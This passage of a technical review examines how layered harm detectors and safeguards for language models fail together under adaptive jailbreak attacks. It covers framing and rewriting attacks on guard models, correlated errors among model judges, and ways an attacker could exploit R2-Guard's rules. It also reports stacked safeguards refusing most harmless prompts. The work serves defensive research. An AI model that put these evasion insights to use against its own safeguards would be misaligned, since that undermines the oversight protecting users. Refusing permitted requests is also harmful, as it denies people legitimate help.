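Two detectors for the same harm can outperform one if they miss different messages. Under the same bell-curve assumption, two detectors with false-alarm rates of about 0.5% each would together block about 1% of harmless messages, and each would miss about 15% of harmful ones. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 2.3% of harmful messages, compared with 10% for a single detector at the same total false-alarm rate. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 8.7%. Above a correlation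 of about 0.6, the pair would do worse than the single detector, unless their false alarms also overlapped enough to allow looser thresholds.

### Majority voting

A majority vote among detectors for the same harm can reduce both misses and false alarms. The table shows three detectors with independent errors, each of which misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
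|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% |
| Block if any of the three flags the message | 0.1% | 3% |
| Block if at least two flag it | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Block only if all three flag it | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Majority voting doesn't suit a system with one detector per harm, because 14 detectors that don't cover violence would outvote the violence detector on every threat.

Because majority voting removes so many false alarms, each voter can have a looser threshold and catch more. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) uses this idea to defend against prompt injection, with different layers of one language model as the voters. If each layer raises false alarms at most 10% of the time and half of them must agree, the paper's bound on the combined false-alarm rate is e^(−0.32n) for n layers, or about 4% for ten layers and 0.2% for twenty. But the proof assumes that non-adjacent layers err almost independently,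 which seems optimistic for parts of the same network.

When errors are correlated, adding voters eventually stops helping. In the mathematical model in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each voter errs when a hidden score is too low, and all the voters share part of that score. If each voter is wrong 10% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the combined vote of even an unlimited number of voters will be wrong about 3.5% of the time. With a correlation of 1, the vote is no better than a single voter.

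A majority vote can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell which one. Unlike someone choosing among legal answers, an operator of harm detectors can block a message whenever any detector flags it and accept the extra false alarms.

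The choice of combining rule depends on which error is worse. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark in which several evaluator models judge the same chatbot response. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, chose its combining rule mainly to miss as few violations as possible and to give repeatable results. It keeps the rule secret so that developers can't use it to get a perfect score.

### What it means to fail together

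Researchers can use at least three different tests to check whether two defences fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that papers often confuse these tests.

| What the test measures | How it works |
|---|---|
| Whether attackers can achieve the same harmful goals against each defence | An attacker works against each defence separately, with different prompts |
| Whether the defences miss the same input | Both defences receive identical prompts |
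| What gets through the assembled system | An attacker works against all the defences running together |

Two defences can fail on the same harmful goals without failing on the same prompts. Suppose one defence blocks odd-looking text and another blocks text with a harmful meaning, and an attacker achieves the same eight of ten harmful goals against each separately. The prompts that beat the first defence are fluent and openly harmful, and the second would catch all of them. The prompts that beat the second are garbled, and the first would catch those.

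Neither result predicts how well the attacker will do against both defences at once. The attacker then needs prompts that look normal and also seem harmless in meaning. They might find such prompts for all eight goals or for none, and the first two tests would have had the same results either way.

The first test can also make two defences look more different than they are. An attacker's search depends partly on luck, so across ten goals it might beat one defence on five and the other on the remaining five. The defences would then appear to have no weaknesses in common, even if each would also miss every prompt that beat the other.

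The joint-miss formula describes only the second test, in which both detectors read the same prompt. In a deployed system, one component may change what the next one receives. If the first component rewrites a message to remove strange formatting, it might also remove the clue that a later detector needed to catch it. Interactions like this can make the assembled system weaker than tests of its parts suggest, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

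Shi and colleagues' altered photos rarely worked on a second detector that received the same input, but that doesn't rule out a photo designed to trigger all four detectors. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, red-teamers had to get past every part of the system with the same attack, so their results measure what the whole system lets through.

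## Do different detectors fail together under adaptive attack?

Researchers first tested a group of specialised neural networks against an adaptive attacker in image recognition. By 2017 they knew that small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make a network misidentify it, but nobody had found a strong defence. One proposal was to replace a single network with many specialised ones, in the hope that an attacker would struggle to fool them all in the same way.

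### The specialists+1 ensemble

In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) started from the observation that a network usually mistakes altered images of one class for only a few other classes. An altered 4, for example, might nearly always be classified as a 9. They altered 5,000 training images and counted which wrong answers a network gave for each class. For each class, they divided all the classes into two groups. One group held the most common wrong answers, enough to cover at least 80% of the mistakes, and the other held the remaining classes, including the correct one.

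For the ten handwritten digits, this produced 20 groups. Abbasi and Gagné trained one specialist on each group and added a generalist trained on all ten digits, so they called the system "specialists+1".

Each digit appears in exactly one of the two groups in every pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all 11 choose the same digit, the system averages their answers and reports high confidence. Otherwise it averages the answers of all 21 networks. In that case, at most ten networks chose the same digit, so the system's confidence can't go much above 10/21, or 48%. An operator can reject any image with confidence below 50%.

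Abbasi and Gagné expected attacks to cause disagreement among the networks. If an attacker alters a 4 so that the generalist answers 9, at least one specialist that was trained on 4s has no 9 in its group and can't make that mistake. But the voting rule can still choose 9 without that specialist's vote, because the altered image only has to fool the 11 networks that cover 9. Some of those were trained without any 4s, so they can't give the right answer.

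The system did well in its first test, which was only a static attack using images altered to fool a separate network. It assigned low confidence to most of the images it misidentified, and it did better than a single network or a group of five generalists. On small colour photos, it also lost confidence in some unaltered images.

### The adaptive test

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the same design with full knowledge of all its networks. They sampled 100 digits and dropped any that the system already got wrong. They were able to alter every remaining digit so that all 11 relevant networks identified it as the same wrong digit, chosen at random. The system therefore accepted every altered digit with the highest possible confidence.

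The specialists did force the attackers to change the images more. He and colleagues measured distortion as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion averaged 2.50 for the specialists, 81.2% more than the 1.38 for a single network. A digit image has 784 pixels, so 2.50 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 9% of its range, compared with 5% for the single network. He and colleagues considered even the larger changes imperceptible. In 33 cases, the randomly chosen wrong digit was one that networks commonly confuse with the true one, which is the kind of mistake the system was designed to expose. The average distortion in those cases was only 1.86.

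This should worry anyone who relies on specialised harm detectors, because these detectors usually overlap far less than the networks in the image system did. An attacker had to fool 11 networks at once in that system, whereas RouteGuard has one detector for each harm.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other researchers had built independently to recognise altered images. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. They also made images to fool each detector separately and tried them on the other two, to find out how far the detectors' weaknesses overlapped.

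| Images made to fool | Also fooled Gong's detector | Also fooled Metzen's detector | Also fooled Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing to the other two, since it missed over 90% of the images that fooled either of them. Gong's and Metzen's detectors looked like a more useful pair, because each caught about half of the images that fooled the other. But Metzen's detector caught 57% of the images made to fool Gong's only because those images weren't designed to fool both. He and colleagues could make images that got past all three detectors at once. The average distortion rose from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18, which they again describe as imperceptible.

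Even components chosen to complement each other gave little protection. A defence called feature squeezing compares a network's answers on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy against an attacker who did not adapt to the defence. An adaptive attack by He and colleagues defeated it on every image in their sample. On digits, the attack needed 23.3% more distortion to defeat the combination than to defeat colour reduction alone, but on photos it needed less.

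### The reply

Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, defended the specialists by choosing the groups slightly differently. This time the attacker had full access to the system. An attack succeeded if the system gave a wrong answer with enough confidence to accept it.

| Attack | Single network | Five generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
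| Digits, two steps | 89.9% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Digits, ten steps | 66.8% | 48.6% | 13.6% |
| Photos, two steps | 86.2% | 42.7% | 34.1% |
| Photos, ten steps | 93.9% | 45.8% | 34.2% |

Attacks succeeded least often against the specialists in every test. On photos, however, most of the improvement came from using several networks, since five generalists that differed only in their random starting weights cut the attack success rate by half or more. The specialist system can have up to 21 networks, so some of its remaining advantage may come from having more networks rather than from specialisation. It also made more mistakes on unaltered photos, where its rate of wrong answers and mistaken rejections was 21.3%, compared with 12.1% for the single network.

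These attacks stopped after two or ten steps, whereas He and colleagues ran an optimiser that kept searching for a small change that worked. The short attacks on digits could change each pixel by around 20% of its range, for a total distortion of up to about 5.6. He and colleagues needed only 2.50 on average. The short attacks therefore probably failed because they searched too little, not because the limit on pixel changes was too tight.

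Abbasi and colleagues came closest to the earlier test when they generated images with a stronger attack on a second specialist system, then tried those images on their own system. It rejected 74% and accepted 26%, although some of the accepted digits were distorted enough to mislead a person. The attacker knew the system's design but not its actual networks.

The two sets of results are compatible, since specialists made quick attacks fail more often but a patient attacker with full access could still defeat them every time. Later research supports He and colleagues' way of testing. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers have repeatedly broken image recognition and language model defences that looked strong against fixed attacks once the attacker could adapt.

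### Seven safeguards on a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023. They chose a model with weak safety training so that the safeguards would sometimes fail, since otherwise they couldn't measure whether the safeguards fail together. Attackers had 100 harmful goals and knew which safeguard they faced.

The researchers ran two adaptive attacks three times each against every safeguard, for a total of 300 attempts. The framing attack searches for text to put around a harmful request. The rewriting attack uses a language model to reword the request itself.

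| Safeguard | How it works | Framing attack succeeded | Rewriting attack succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual surface features | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's activations at an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
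| Middle probe | Reads the activations at a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | Tries four garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and responses with a separate 8-billion-parameter model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference against the framing attack. The likelihood filter blocked none of these prompts, although it blocked every prompt that contained a well-known string of gibberish. The middle probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts and none of the disguised ones.

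Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards were vulnerable to the same goals by attacking each safeguard separately and calculating the correlation between the results. A high correlation could arise simply because some goals are easier to achieve than others, whatever the safeguard. They therefore also ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, and the results of those runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.620.

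The joint-miss formula implies that an attack with a 74% success rate and that correlation would achieve about 67% of the goals in both of two runs, compared with 55% if the runs were independent. Two safeguards that had no effect would therefore appear to share many weaknesses.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs exceeded the control of 0.620, by no more than 0.026. The three estimates behind the control differed by as much as 0.094, so the experiment couldn't distinguish any pair from it. Adjusting for how easily each goal could be achieved against the undefended model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion, with only one pair above its control of 0.296.

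These results show that finding the same weak points in two safeguards attacked separately is poor evidence that their mechanisms share a blind spot, but they don't show that the safeguards fail independently. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations close to zero, but this is weak evidence about diversity because the guard blocked so much of the framing attack that there were hardly any failures to compare.

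### The guard model under a different attack

The rewriting attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the framing attack. It also needed fewer candidate prompts, a median of 24 per goal instead of 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that this is because the guard detects the framing attack's output as a jailbreak, while the rewritten requests look harmless.

Rewriting attempts failed 81% of the time against the guard and 78% of the time with no safeguard. This small difference may understate how much the guard helped, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked on the undefended model. Even so, the guard's large advantage in the first test had almost disappeared.

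The refusal prompt showed the opposite pattern. It did nothing against the framing attack but was the best safeguard against the rewriting attack, reducing its success rate from 22% to 7%. This contrast is a better argument for using different safeguards than any of the correlations. An operator who expects both attacks has a reason to use both the guard and the refusal prompt, although doing so means refusing more harmless requests.

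### The same prompts and the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so both passed on the undefended model's responses and failed on exactly the same prompts. The resulting correlation of 1.000 does not by itself show a shared blind spot. The anomaly filter blocked seven prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

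The correlation between two safeguards is easy to misread unless researchers also run the undefended model on the same prompts. For most pairs, how much each safeguard changed the undefended model's responses predicted the correlation almost exactly. Both safeguards changed the responses substantially in only three pairs, and even in those, the pairing lowered the correlation by at most 0.055.

The researchers then used the framing attack directly on several combinations of safeguards. For comparison, they predicted its success rate against each combination by counting the goals it had achieved against every safeguard in that combination when each was attacked alone.

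| Combination | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter and perturbation vote | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Using six safeguards did reduce attack success, but by about 7 percentage points rather than the 17 the prediction implied.

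Chance in the attacker's search could explain much of the gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between safeguards. The two filters blocked almost nothing, so attacking the model with both in place was nearly the same as attacking the bare model, and the attack succeeded 72% of the time. The prediction was lower because it counted only goals achieved in both of two separate searches. Requiring success in two searches against the bare model would produce a similar drop, from 74% to 67%, without any interaction. Whatever the cause, an operator who combined results from separate tests would have overestimated the protection.

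The evidence for interactions is much stronger on harmless prompts, because no search was involved. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of these prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled system refused 83%, and the additional 23% were prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change how the model responds, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts designed to test for over-refusal, the assembled system refused all but two.

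Adding six safeguards to the guard model reduced the framing attack's success rate from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to be meaningful, but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%.

### A model with stronger safety training

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, another 2023 model, which refuses far more often. Without safeguards, the framing attack succeeded against it only about 15% of the time. With so few successes, the three control correlations varied too widely (0.171 to 0.504) to serve as a baseline for judging any pair.

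When the assembled system had six safeguards and no guard model, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with a predicted 1.3%. With the refusal prompt alone, it succeeded 5.3% of the time, so the other five safeguards added no measurable protection. With the guard model added as a seventh safeguard, the system blocked all 300 attempts but also refused every harmless prompt. Without any safeguards, the model already refused half of the harmless prompts in one set and 88% in the other.

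On this model, a high block rate was weak evidence of protection. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it, and its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

These experiments can't show whether two capable detectors for different types of harm would fail together. The seven safeguards work in different ways, but each is meant to catch harmful requests of any kind rather than one kind, such as self-harm or cyberattacks. Five of them did almost nothing against the framing attack, and the strongest failed too rarely to compare with the others. The experiments also cover only single messages to small, older models.

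### Correlated errors between language models

Studies of language models used as judges provide more evidence about capable systems. These judges evaluate other models' answers, which is similar to what harm detectors and agents built on language models do. Researchers can give several judges the same inputs and compare their mistakes.

The studies often convert the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of judges:

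effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is how many independent judges would give an equally reliable average error rate. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. Their main group had ten judges, made by pairing each of five small open models with two prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206)).

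More capable models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more correlated. On a general benchmark, the judges GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.56. On a safety dataset, they averaged only 71%, with a correlation of 0.60, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge. Although they came from different companies, the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

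*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem in nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and on all three datasets of this kind the best single model matched or beat the majority vote.

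Difficulty explained most of the correlation in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment but only 7% of the shortfall in Kohli's main test, or 14% with a finer measure. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often attacks succeeded against the undefended model, while Kohli measured it by how much human annotators disagreed. The same items may be hard for different language models for reasons largely unrelated to what people find hard. Human reviewers therefore can't reliably predict which inputs a group of detectors will miss together.

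Other studies have found shared errors on very different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested medical models in groups of three and found that many high-risk errors were unanimous, so voting could not have corrected them.

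*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the highest correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models fail together, because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Forecasters who knew nothing and guessed around 50% would also have highly correlated errors by this measure. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

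### What specialised detectors share

Specialised detectors often share an underlying model. RouteGuard's five detectors have the same base model, and the community agents that Gajewska and colleagues built all run on Gemini.

Detectors with different names can also be related. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists the origins of four public detectors. Aegis is a version of Llama 3, MD-Judge is a version of Mistral, ShieldGemma 2 is based on Gemma 2, and Llama Guard 3 belongs to Meta's Llama family. An operator who paired Llama Guard 3 with Aegis would therefore have two detectors built on closely related models. The attack results from Kang and colleagues don't show how much this matters, because they give the share of prompts that each detector missed, not whether the detectors missed the same ones.

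Studies of model judges give a rough idea of how much detectors' errors overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check labels for online shopping data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Changing the prompt added much less independence than changing the model family, which is discouraging for systems whose agents all run on one model.

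The table applies some of these correlations to two harm detectors that cover the same harm and each miss 10% of harmful messages.

| Relationship between the models | Measured error correlation | Messages both detectors would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 1.0% |
| Leading model and small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
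| Same base and training, different random seed (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.36–0.39 | 4.2–4.5% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Leading models from three companies, safety data (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 6.4% |

These numbers are only illustrative, because the tasks and error rates differ from those of harm detection. Still, they suggest that buying detectors from different companies isn't enough to make them independent. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had almost the same average correlation (0.42) as three models from Google (0.40). Models can fail together because they share a base model, but also because they are good at the same things.

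The error correlation between a leading model and a small one is much lower, at 0.07. Part of the reason is that the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, when guessing would give half, and random mistakes don't correlate with another model's mistakes. Low correlation of this kind doesn't make a judge useful. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, majority accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5% on the general benchmark and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety data. But the three-company group alone reached 93.3% on the general benchmark.

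Nobody was trying to fool the judges in these studies. A correlation describes only the inputs tested, while an attacker looks for inputs that every detector misses, however rare they are. The three image detectors studied by He and colleagues disagreed about many altered images, but the researchers still found images that fooled all three.

In a system like RouteGuard, whose detectors rarely back each other up, a common base model poses a different risk. A disguise that hides a malware request from the cybersecurity detector might also hide a threat from the physical-harm detector, because both started with the same weights. An attacker could then reuse one disguise across every harm the system covers, which is the weakness critics attribute to a single general detector. Researchers could measure this with a transfer test like He and colleagues', applying the disguises that beat one specialised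 detector to requests in another's domain and counting how many get through. If few did, specialisation would limit the damage from a successful attack even without providing redundancy.

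## Combining per-harm scores into one decision

An attack often lowers detectors' scores without bringing all of them close to zero. A disguised request for self-harm methods might still score 0.4 for self-harm and 0.3 for violence, and whether the system blocks it depends on how the aggregator combines those scores. An attacker can target the aggregator, but it can also make the system harder to fool by using evidence that is too weak in any one category to justify blocking.

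The simplest aggregator takes the highest score. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks a message if any score reaches 0.5, so false alarms from the separate detectors accumulate. It also ignores every score except the highest, so five scores of 0.4 have the same effect as one.

A weighted average uses all the scores but can dilute a clear warning. If five detectors have equal weight, and the self-harm detector scores 0.9 while the other four score 0, the average is 0.18. To avoid this, the aggregator has to give most of the weight to the detector most relevant to each message, which is close to what a router does.

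### Adding logical rules

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) combines scores using rules about how harms relate to one another. The published version (2025) draws on five existing detectors, up from three in the 2024 version, and has 52 rules. Of the 52, 35 connect a harm category to the overall verdict, such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and the other 17 connect categories to each other, such as "self-harm intent implies self-harm".

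Each rule has a weight w, and breaking a rule makes a conclusion less likely without ruling it out. The system considers every way of assigning "true" or "false" to the categories and to the verdict "unsafe". For each assignment it calculates

F = (probability of the assignment according to the scores) × exp(total weight of the rules it satisfies).

The output is the share of the total F that comes from assignments in which "unsafe" is true.

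For example, a system might have a single rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", with a weight of 1, and detectors that score a message 0.6 for self-harm and 0.48 for being unsafe overall.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from the scores | Rule satisfied? | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208 | Yes | 0.565 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 | Yes | 0.522 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 | No | 0.312 |
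| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 | Yes | 0.783 |

The two "unsafe" rows add up to 1.305 out of a total of 2.182, so the output is 0.60. The rule has moved the message from just below a threshold of 0.5 to well above it. But if an attacker lowers the self-harm score to 0.1, the output falls to 0.496, and the message gets through.

If p is the self-harm score and q the overall score, the calculation for one rule reduces to

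output = q / (1 − p(1 − q)(1 − e^(−w))).

When p is zero, the output is just q, so the rule helps only while the self-harm detector still registers something.

R2-Guard's actual weights are larger, averaging 5.57, so each broken rule makes an assignment about 260 times less likely. Kang and Li can set the weights without real training data by generating random category scores and labelling a case unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5. The exact weights hardly matter. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, giving every rule a weight of 10 worked slightly better than learning the weights. Keeping them secret would therefore barely hinder an attacker, who could assume any large value.

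With 35 categories and one verdict, there are 2³⁶ possible assignments, or about 69 billion. A faster version of R2-Guard puts related categories into groups and works through one group at a time, updating the overall score as it goes. Five groups of seven categories would need 5 × 2⁸ = 1,280 assignments. In Kang and Li's tests, this version was as accurate as the full calculation and took 6% of the time. The whole system took 1.35 seconds per message, while Llama Guard, one of its detectors, took 1.34 seconds on its own.

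### How the rules change a decision

The next table compares the three kinds of aggregator on five unrelated categories. The last column uses only rules of the form "this harm implies unsafe", each with a weight of 5.57.

| Scores | Highest category score | Equal-weight average | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category at 0.9, four at 0, overall score 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Five categories at 0.2, overall score 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
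| One category at 0.6, four at 0, overall score 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

In the second row, the rules add up weak evidence that the other aggregators ignore. This can add robustness, because the rules may block an attack that only slightly raises the scores in several categories. However, a harmless summary of a crime novel could have the same scores, and the rules would block that too.

In the third row, the rules let the low overall score outweigh a self-harm score high enough for the highest-score aggregator to block the message. With the overall score at 0.1, the self-harm score would have to reach about 0.89 before the rules blocked anything. If the overall score comes from a separate model output, an attacker could concentrate on lowering that one number. A designer can prevent this by calculating the overall score from the category scores, so that it can't fall far below them.

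Adding up scores also treats them as independent evidence. R2-Guard uses self-harm scores from OpenAI's detector, Llama Guard and Aegis, but two of the three Aegis detectors are fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard. If Llama Guard and an Aegis detector based on it both wrongly score a harmless message as self-harm, the rules count one mistake twice.

### R2-Guard under attack

Kang and Li tested the system on AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts, with a threshold of 0.5 for every detector. Five of their attacks add strings of characters that an optimiser found to work on some model, and a sixth evolves the wording of a jailbreak. In two more, PAIR and TAP, a language model keeps rewriting the request in response to feedback.

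| System | Detected without attack | Average over six attacks | Detected under PAIR | Detected under TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 82.4% | 61.9% | 49.1% | 10.1% |
| Highest category score | 88.3% | 74.7% | 55.7% | 27.8% |
| R2-Guard | 100% | 98.7% | 58.1% | 37.5% |

Over the six attacks, R2-Guard led Llama Guard by 36.8 percentage points and the highest-score aggregator by 24, but almost half of each lead existed before the attacks. R2-Guard lost only 1.3 points under attack, while the highest-score aggregator lost 13.6.

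AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so these tests didn't measure false alarms. A detector that blocked everything would have scored 100% in every column. Since rules like "self-harm implies unsafe" can only raise the overall score, we should expect R2-Guard to flag more messages, harmful or not, at a fixed threshold. A fairer test would compare the two aggregators at the same false-alarm rate.

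But R2-Guard's rules do seem to help it separate harmful messages from harmless ones, rather than simply block everything. On six benchmarks that include harmless prompts, its average AUPRC was 0.882, compared with 0.833 for using the highest per-harm score and 0.772 for Llama Guard. AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds, and a perfect detector scores 1. These results don't show how many harmless messages R2-Guard blocks at a threshold of 0.5, or how well it separates harmful from harmless messages under attack.

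The comparison with Llama Guard also mixes the effect of the rules with the effect of using several detectors. The highest-score aggregator is a better baseline because it's meant to use the same category scores. Kang and Li also tested the rules on one detector at a time, but only on unattacked prompts. With OpenAI's scores alone, the rules raised AUPRC from 0.870 to 0.907, so some of the gain on those prompts comes from the rules themselves.

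The better baseline, the highest-score aggregator, also has a problem. It blocks whenever any of its detectors would, and according to the published paper those detectors include Aegis, so it should catch at least as much as Aegis at the same threshold. Yet it caught 74.7% of attacked prompts on average, while one Aegis detector alone caught 83.3%. The figures for R2-Guard and the highest-score aggregator are identical to those in the 2024 version, which didn't use Aegis, so Kang and Li may have carried them over without rerunning the tests. A baseline that really included Aegis would cut R2-Guard's lead from 24 points to about 15 or less.

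### The most adaptive attacks

Kang and Li adapted one of the six attacks to R2-Guard. They trained a small language model to imitate R2-Guard's verdicts, then optimised strings against this copy and tried them on the real system. R2-Guard still caught 97.3% of the prompts. But the copy was a single network that only answered "safe" or "unsafe", with no category scores or rules to exploit. Strings that work on a copy may also fail on the original for reasons unrelated to the aggregator, so the result is weak evidence of how well R2-Guard would withstand an attacker who can optimise strings against it directly.

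R2-Guard did much worse against rewritten prompts, missing 42% under PAIR and 62% under TAP. Its lead over the highest-score aggregator shrank to 2.4 points under PAIR and 9.7 under TAP, so the rules had little signal to combine when the wording itself looked less harmful.

Kang and Li reply that some rewritten prompts really were less harmful. For example, an attack might change "grab the gun" to "grab the water gun", and a detector would be right to let that through. They call for a fairer benchmark. Building one would require checking whether the protected model's response was still harmful, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did. In their tests, the guard model let through far more successful attacks when the attacker rewrote requests, so softened meaning probably isn't the whole explanation.

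### Do the rules make an attacker's job harder?

Kang and Li attribute R2-Guard's robustness to the fact that an attacker must lower the unsafety score while keeping all the category scores consistent with the rules. But an attacker can satisfy the rules just by making a message look harmless in every category, because a rule of the form "A implies B" is broken only when A is true and B is false. Lowering all the scores at once is harder. The highest-score aggregator also requires this, though the scores don't have to go as low.

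The rules between categories can even help an attacker. Suppose a message scores 0.6 for self-harm intent, 0.6 for self-harm and 0.48 overall, and every rule has a weight of 5.57. The attacker lowers only the self-harm score.

| Self-harm score | Output without "intent implies self-harm" | Output with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no attack) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

With the extra rule, the message gets through once the self-harm score reaches zero. The intent score is still 0.6, but the rule discounts it because it contradicts the self-harm score. Someone who knows the rules could therefore look for broad categories like self-harm, whose scores affect how much the narrower ones count.

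Discounting isolated high scores may help on ordinary prompts, because such scores are often mistakes and discounting them should prevent false alarms. In Kang and Li's experiments, the rules from categories to "unsafe" raised average AUPRC only from 0.833 to 0.841, while adding the rules between categories raised it to 0.882. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the formula. Using only the rules between categories should leave the overall score unchanged, just as setting every weight to zero does, but on OpenAI's dataset AUPRC was 0.275 with only those rules and 0.854 with every weight set to zero.

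R2-Guard also doesn't cross-check its detectors. All 17 rules between categories connect two scores from the same detector, such as OpenAI's scores for self-harm intent and self-harm. No rule connects OpenAI's self-harm score to Llama Guard's, even though a disagreement between them would be a useful warning if an attack had fooled only one.

### Tolerating one wrong score

Similar ideas have since appeared in other fields. *GuardAD* (2026) applies a form of Markov logic, the framework behind R2-Guard's rules, to driving models, where it raised scores in common traffic scenes by about three percentage points. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) is more relevant to attacks. It covers image recognition systems that first estimate attributes such as colour and shape, then use a circuit of learned probabilities to identify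 the object.

Chen and Zhao prove that an attack can't change the final probabilities by more than the sum of the changes it causes in the attribute probabilities. If it shifts the colour probabilities by 0.1 and the shape probabilities by 0.05, the final probabilities shift by at most 0.15. The reasoning stage therefore adds no weakness of its own, though it doesn't correct the changed attribute probabilities. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent once the image is known. It doesn't apply directly to R2-Guard, which uses a different formula. The bound would also be of little use with 35 categories, because a change of 0.03 in each would put the limit at 1.05, and a probability can never change by more than 1.

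They also found a way to combine attributes that does correct some errors. A no-entry sign is red and round with a bar across it. If an attack makes it look blue, the result is a combination that matches no known sign, and the ordinary circuit may choose the wrong one. The improved system counts such combinations towards the closest known sign. If any two signs differ in at least d attributes, it can tolerate

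r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong attributes, which means one error when d is 3 and two when d is 5. It resisted three types of attack better than comparable systems while staying accurate on unaltered images, although Chen and Zhao's theory predicts some trade-off between the two.

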